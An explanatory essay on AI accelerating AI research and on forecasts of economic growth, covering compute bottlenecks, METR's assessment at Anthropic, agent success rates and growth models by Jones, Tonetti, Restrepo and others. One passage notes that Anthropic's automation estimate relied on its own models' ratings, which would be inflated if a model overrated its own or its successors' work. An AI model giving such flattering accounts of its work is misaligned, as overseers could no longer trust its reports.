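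The ratio also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, but companies have also bought chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If we give staff a weight of one third and chips two thirds, research input has grown about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.85.

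The basic equation assumes that AI can do every research task. In Tadepalli's model, AI can't do them all, so a takeoff requires both efficiency and the automation share to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If only the automation share rises, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He cautions that this share isn't the probability of a takeoff. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. He counts better work on the same task as a gain in efficiency, so progress may depend more on how well and how cheaply AI does its current tasks than on how soon it takes on new ones.

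Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, although they think the figure has been rising.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, which takes chips. If AI multiplied the number of ideas but not the number of chips, most might have to wait for testing. Returns to intelligence in AI research would then saturate, unless better thinking could reduce the number or size of the experiments needed.

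Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute computing and labor for each other. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how much computing the companies used per employee as the price of computing changed relative to wages.

Two ways of measuring experiments gave opposite results. Measuring them by raw computing power gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which suggests that chips and researchers are good substitutes. Adjusting for the size of the leading models gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

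The two answers differ because models grew so quickly. The price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more computing per employee, as we'd expect if computing could replace people. But an experiment on a nearly full-sized model became more expensive relative to wages, because it needed so many more calculations. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

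The choice makes a large difference. The table covers a hypothetical case in which thinking and chips start out equally important, and AI then supplies a thousand times as much thinking while the supply of chips stays the same.

| How Whitfill and Wu measured experiments | σ | Effective research |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | 330 times as much |
| Raw computing power, with prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 16 times as much |
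| Tests on nearly full-sized models | about 0 | no change |

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips can support only a limited amount of research. Software alone could then produce a takeoff only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because progress would then have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers.

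Their data are too weak to show which row is right. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could badly distort the estimate near zero. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about 90 per cent for the share of OpenAI's research and development computing that went to experiments in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

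Small experiments might get around the bottleneck. If researchers could reliably predict how a method would work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant. But an AI that was better at designing and interpreting small tests would need fewer chips for the same research, so the limit that chips place on research would rise as the AI improved.

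Some parts of AI research also have limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the programs that run calculations on a chip use half of its capacity, better programs can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most with this kind of work, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster. The researchers therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows as the easily improved parts approach their limits.

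### Anthropic's pace of progress

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

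METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If that guess is right, σ can't be zero, because if σ were zero, extra thinking without extra chips would have achieved nothing.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

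Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if only software has accelerated, it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, speeding up software research two- to threefold with the same chips takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, so Cotra puts the current labour multiple at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

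These figures suggest steeply diminishing returns, since ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. But doubling progress is still a very large gain, so returns don't appear to have saturated. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, warns that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up research further.

A doubling in pace doesn't show that λ is greater than β, because in the feedback equation a single large increase in research also speeds up progress at first. The effect then fades if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. A pace that kept rising for several years while the company's staff and chips stayed the same would be stronger evidence of a takeoff. Anthropic's staff and chips changed, and a single year is too short to tell.

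### Which research tasks AI can do

AI's contribution to AI research is uneven, according to OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded without help 46 per cent of the time on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

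If agents completely took over 46 per cent of researchers' work and people did the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law implies that research would go 1.85 times as fast. The figure would be 4.8 times if all the work were like monitoring, but only 1.3 times if it were all like writing that code. Further improvement in agents would speed up research most on the tasks where they still fail.

The rising success rates show that returns to better models haven't run out on these tasks, but they don't measure how much the finished work contributed to better AI. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. They understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks in October than in March, and overstate it if researchers had learned to avoid the agents' weaknesses.

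Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 types of task, weighted each type by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the estimate would be too high if a model overrated its own work or that of its successors.

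Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude could lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the company could be close to full automation by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first ones. The time a task takes is also a poor guide to its importance. A researcher may need only an afternoon to decide which of two ideas gets a month on thousands of chips, but a bad choice wastes that month of computing.

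AI doesn't yet seem to be good at such choices. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

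These results suggest that models have become much better at carrying out research without becoming better at choosing it. That could become a bottleneck, though not necessarily a lasting one, since the test doesn't show that models can't learn the skill. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would have worked. It would be better to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results, but that would be far more expensive.

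OpenAI reported in September that its human researchers still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also cautions that progress probably won't rise as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

### Why a takeoff might not reach the economy

To keep a takeoff going, AI needs only the abilities that help it improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities and distinguish them from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. A model could become far better at making other models train faster without becoming any better at running a hotel.

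Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but notes that these consist mostly of programming and mathematics. AI companies have concentrated on these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research alone can't close this gap. He thinks models become good at what they can practise, and for most work AI companies have descriptions of the job but no record of anyone doing it. Books about negotiation, for example, don't contain thousands of complete negotiations with their results. He thinks simulations wouldn't help much, because nobody knows what customers want until a business offers them something. An AI that improved itself in isolation would score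 higher and higher on its own tests, but its scores would become less meaningful. He points out that people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass one popular automatic test.

Reed admits that part of this is guesswork, and there is some evidence against it, since Anthropic's models gained skill at robotics from general scaling. If many skills improve this way, the gains from faster AI research would spread to other work without much practice in each occupation. AI researchers might also find methods that let a model learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, although Reed doubts they could develop such methods without real jobs to test them on.

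Even broad improvements would take time to raise output, because new drugs would still need clinical trials and new factories would still need builders. Simulations of economic growth differ greatly in their estimates of how long such delays would last.

A takeoff may also need revenue from the wider economy to continue. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second, slower feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue and the revenue pays for more chips. If experiments are the main bottleneck, AI companies will need those chips to keep progress accelerating. A model that was very good at AI research but of little use to anyone else would not bring in the money to buy them.

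## What the limits imply for forecasts of economic growth

Faster AI research raises GDP only through the work that AI then does in the rest of the economy, so a growth forecast depends on how many tasks AI takes over and how much it cuts the cost of each. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated both in 2024. As 梁 explains in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (2026), Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, multiplying the affected tasks' share of GDP by their average cost saving to get the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital.

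Acemoglu estimated that about 20 per cent of US work was exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, which comes to 4.6 per cent of the economy. He averaged the gains from two early trials, 14 per cent in call centres and 40 per cent among writers, to get a saving of 27 per cent of labour costs, or about 14.4 per cent of all costs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66 per cent over ten years, which is less than the US usually gains in one year.

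Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method later that year and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. They argued that AI could affect far more tasks and that cheaper computing would make more of them worth automating. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 per cent, a gain of 7 per cent in a decade would require AI to affect about half of the economy.

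Merali's estimate of a 20 per cent gain in a decade depends on models continuing to improve. If task times fell by 8 per cent a year for ten years, a task would take 57 per cent less time. By Acemoglu's rule, the affected tasks would have to make up about 35 per cent of GDP to produce a 20 per cent gain. The 8 per cent trend is doubtful, because it partly measures the benefit of having any model at all.

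| Forecast | Main assumption | Gain over ten years | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI affects 4.6% of the economy and saves as much as early chatbots did | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI affects a much larger share | about 7% | 0.7% |
| Merali | Each year's models keep saving more time | about 20% | 1.8% |

Acemoglu's forecast leaves out improvements in AI, but including them wouldn't raise it without limit. If AI did the 4.6 per cent of tasks in his forecast perfectly and at no cost, output would rise by only about 7 per cent, assuming that resources can move between tasks and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. A much larger rise would require AI to take over more of the economy.

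### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti looked to history to find out how much growth comes from better machines and how much from giving machines more to do. In their March 2026 draft, which they labelled preliminary, Jones and Tonetti divide US productivity growth as follows:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. For US private business since 1950, it is about −0.1 per cent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 per cent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year, which matches the recorded figure, so nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people.

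Jones and Tonetti also asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on any task they weren't already doing in 1950. The tasks they did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing, and TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 per cent lower. For machines in general, returns to doing the same tasks better saturated, and growth continued because machines took on a growing share of tasks.

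Automating a task adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine gets cheaper and better while the worker would have stayed much the same.

The weak part of this accounting is the history of the automation share. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate the share done by machines in each decade, which came to about a third in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation proceeded at half that pace, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. The choice of σ matters less. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87 to 57 per cent. The headline figure has also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a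 summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

### A slow future and a fast one

Jones and Tonetti extended the model into the future and let automation speed up research, which improves machines and so leads to more automation. In their slow scenario, machines keep improving at the rate typical of US business. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

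In the fast scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In the equations, incomes become infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. The scenario starts with growth at 4.2 per cent, well above the actual US rate, so actual growth would first have to rise to that level.

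The strength of the feedback decides where each path ends. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ, that combines how easily research produces new ideas with how much those ideas improve machines. When Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

The slow scenario has a Φ of 0.95. With population growing at 1 per cent a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19 per cent a year. It would reach 9 per cent if Φ were 0.90, and only 1 per cent if Φ were 0.5. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, as in the fast scenario, where Φ is about 2. A small error in Φ therefore greatly changes the long-run growth forecast, but in the slow scenario the difference would take generations to show.

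Slides that Chad Jones presented in May 2026 show faster growth on both paths, with the fast one now reaching 13 per cent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti issued another version of the paper in November. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely 2026) reports two results from a recent version. If tasks worth 1 per cent of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 per cent, but if they become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 per cent.

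The CES formula gives exactly that fall if σ is 0.2 and nobody can work around the failure. With σ at 0.3, the fall is 39 per cent. Strong complementarity between tasks therefore limits and slows the gains from AI, and it also makes the damage from a failure large and sudden. In practice, people find ways around failures. When the system that calculates aircraft weight and balance failed at Delta in November 2026, crews did the work by hand, and the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights but kept flying.

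### Why growth explodes only when the last weak links go

Suppose machines can produce unlimited amounts of everything except tasks that make up 5 per cent of today's spending, such as caring for a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building. With σ at 0.3, output rises to 3.6 times today's level if the number of people doing those tasks stays the same, and to 72 times if everyone moves into them. Either way, output then grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5 per cent a year, which is slower than the economy grows now.

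Removing the last 5 per cent changes this because machines can then make more machines without human labour. Suppose it takes £2.50 of machinery to produce £1 of output a year, people invest a fifth of output in new machinery, and 5 per cent of the machinery wears out each year. New machinery adds 8 per cent to the stock each year, so after wear the stock and output both grow by 3 per cent a year.

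If machines then become twice as productive, £1.25 of machinery produces £1 of output. The same fifth of output now adds 16 per cent to the stock each year, for net growth of 11 per cent. If their productivity doubles again, the stock grows by 27 per cent a year. Each improvement permanently raises the growth rate, and faster growth pays for more research, which brings the next improvement sooner.

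As long as people still do an essential task, adding machines can't keep raising output. Extra machines have to share the same number of workers, so each one adds less output than the one before, and eventually investment only replaces the machines that wear out.

### The case for much faster growth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) doubts that every task left to people would hold back growth. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price will rise without limit. Accessory work, perhaps including fine dining and literature, can stay at today's level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is a bottleneck. But if professional sport is accessory work, growth doesn't depend on machines replacing the players.

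Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, directing machines where the work is physical, and that computing power will grow without limit. He proves that the economy then automates all bottleneck work. No bottleneck could be left to people alone, because a growing economy would soon need more of that work than a fixed number of people could supply. From then on, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Total computing power rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 per cent a year. If computing power grew that fast in Restrepo's economy, output would double every 2.7 years.

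Growth would be steady rather than explosive, even if AI did all the research. But workers would not share in it for long. If computers could do a lawyer's work for £30,000 a year, no firm would pay a lawyer more than that, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

Restrepo describes the economy's long-run state but not how long it takes to get there. He also takes the growth of computing as given, although new data centres need land, power and factories. Which work is accessory may also depend on how people spend their money. If people offer more and more for human nurses once machines have made everything else cheap, nursing is a bottleneck.

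Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled automation in 2024 by ranking tasks by the computing power they require. If the hardest human task needs a finite amount, growing computing power eventually automates every task, and output can grow as fast as people build machines. If there is always a harder task, people may keep useful work and rising wages indefinitely. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, adds investors who foresee the profits from automation and put a large part of the world's output into chips. The chips automate more work, which raises output and pays for more chips, so growth can speed up well before AI can do every task.

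In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model misses what is new about AI. New ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it would earn the most. Companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, though, so the historical rate of automation already includes its effect. Coey's objection would change the forecast only if AI made it easier to direct research at bottlenecks.

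Coey's point about tasks that people and machines do together is stronger. In the model, a machine either replaces a person at a task or gives no direct help with it. But an AI that told an electrician where a fault was would make the electrician faster at a task that was holding back growth. If such help made people 3 per cent better each year at the work machines couldn't do alone, long-run growth would be at least 3 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent in the model.

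The model also does not separately represent AI that improves AI, or digital workers that companies can copy. Coey adds that AI may change the parameters themselves, for example by helping scientists combine earlier results. He concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. A related point from Epoch AI's podcast, Epoch After Hours, is that leaving a bottleneck out of a growth model can bias the forecast in either direction. The forecast is too high if the missing bottleneck will slow AI down, but it may be too low if the bottleneck slowed people down in the past and AI removes it.

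Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. He accepts the weak-link argument but thinks humans will soon stop being the weak links. In his view, AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, and the data behind the model, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. He expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, including any of the supposedly difficult tasks that growth requires.

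Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how much depends on this. They give a rough rule for the strength of the feedback:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43x) / 3%

The automation rate, x, is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. It has averaged 1.7 per cent since 1950. By this rule, Φ reaches 1 when x is about 1.75 per cent, so a pace slightly faster than the historical average would eventually make growth explode. The dispute is mainly about how soon this would happen. People did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate they would do 14 per cent in 2040, but if x rose to 10 per cent a year they would do only 3.5 per cent.

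McCluskey's date also requires enough robots. Factories had about 5 million in 2025. If that number doubled every year from 2030, it would pass 5 billion in 2040, more than the number of workers in the world today. The number now doubles about every eight years, so his forecast requires an unprecedented increase in manufacturing, as well as much more capable robots.

### What double-digit growth would require

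Many people who work in AI expect double-digit growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote forecasts of 10 to 15 per cent a year from Dario Amodei and of 30 per cent or more from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, instead of asking for a growth rate. Someone who answers "twice as rich" is predicting growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

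The two economists think AI's capabilities are already exploding, and they show that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth. They consider it extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because they think all of the following would have to happen:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes, rather than on personal services or scarce goods such as land.
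- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 60 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five happening would be only 8 per cent. The combined chance would be higher because they aren't independent. An AI that automated research, for example, would also speed up automation elsewhere. Moll and Imas call growth of 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet even if growth reached 12 per cent.

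Surveys and collected forecasts show the same divide. The economist Tom Cunningham gathered published predictions for 2025 to 2035 and grouped them by whether they came from AI insiders or from economists and institutions. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that their starting beliefs differ more than their beliefs about AI.

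Economists start from the fact that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, a period that saw the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist notes that these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth from slowing, and that AI could play the same role.

New evidence closes such a gap slowly. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of double-digit growth within 15 years and an AI researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. They then see a result that is five times as likely if such growth is coming as if it is not. If both reason correctly, the economist should move to about 5 per cent and the researcher to about 83 per cent.

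The divide doesn't depend simply on who employs the forecaster. Chad Jones, whose model produces some of the lowest growth forecasts, began working for Anthropic on 30 June 2026. According to the disclosure in a Chinese translation of his journal article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the company approached him after he had finished the article. In it, Jones accepts that growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links.

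### Why AI is hard to find in the productivity figures

Frey reports in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. It grew by about 3 per cent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of firms working people and machines harder, rose by only 0.2 per cent over a year. Messer wrote in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (October 2026) that the productivity data still didn't show an AI boom.

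The effect of AI on growth so far would be hard to see even if returns to capability had not saturated, so slow growth alongside rapidly improving models doesn't show that they have. Suppose half of all workers use AI, save 4 per cent of their time and spend all of it producing more. Output per hour rises by 2 per cent. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.7 percentage points a year, and US productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons.

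Slow adoption is another possibility. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains appeared in the mid-1990s. Messer blames companies for using AI to cut costs instead of building new things. Imas and co-authors argue, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, that the timing of the gains depends on when AI becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. If so, AI could pass the first threshold years before the second, which would delay much of the gain.

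The statistics may also miss some gains. If an accountant uses AI to do the same £1,000 job for £100, output hasn't changed, but a statistician who doesn't realise it is the same job will record a fall. Firms also spend staff time reorganising around AI. National accounts mostly record this as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity is too low while firms are reorganising and too high once the benefits arrive. GDP would also leave out most of the value of a treatment that gave people ten more healthy years.

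Finally, AI may be making some tasks much faster while the rest of the process limits output, as the theory of weak links predicts. Each of these explanations would produce a different pattern in more detailed data.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Returns to capability have saturated | Firms that already use AI heavily gain nothing from a better model |
| Adoption is slow | Heavy users pull ahead, and national growth rises as other firms copy them |
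| Statistics miss the gains | Counts of work done, such as claims settled, rise faster than recorded output |
| Other tasks hold back output | AI's part of the work speeds up, and queues grow at the next step |

The evidence so far fits slow adoption and bottlenecks better than saturated capability. Most firms in Ramp's data still spend very little on AI, while the heaviest users keep paying extra for the best models. But spending shows what firms expect to gain, and some of those expectations may be wrong.

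Statistical agencies could test for saturation by linking data on firms' AI use to the output and hours those firms already report. If firms that already used AI heavily switched to a major new model and then grew no faster than similar firms that kept an older one, returns to capability would probably have saturated for the work they do. The comparison would have to run for several years, since firms might need that long to reorganise around a better model.
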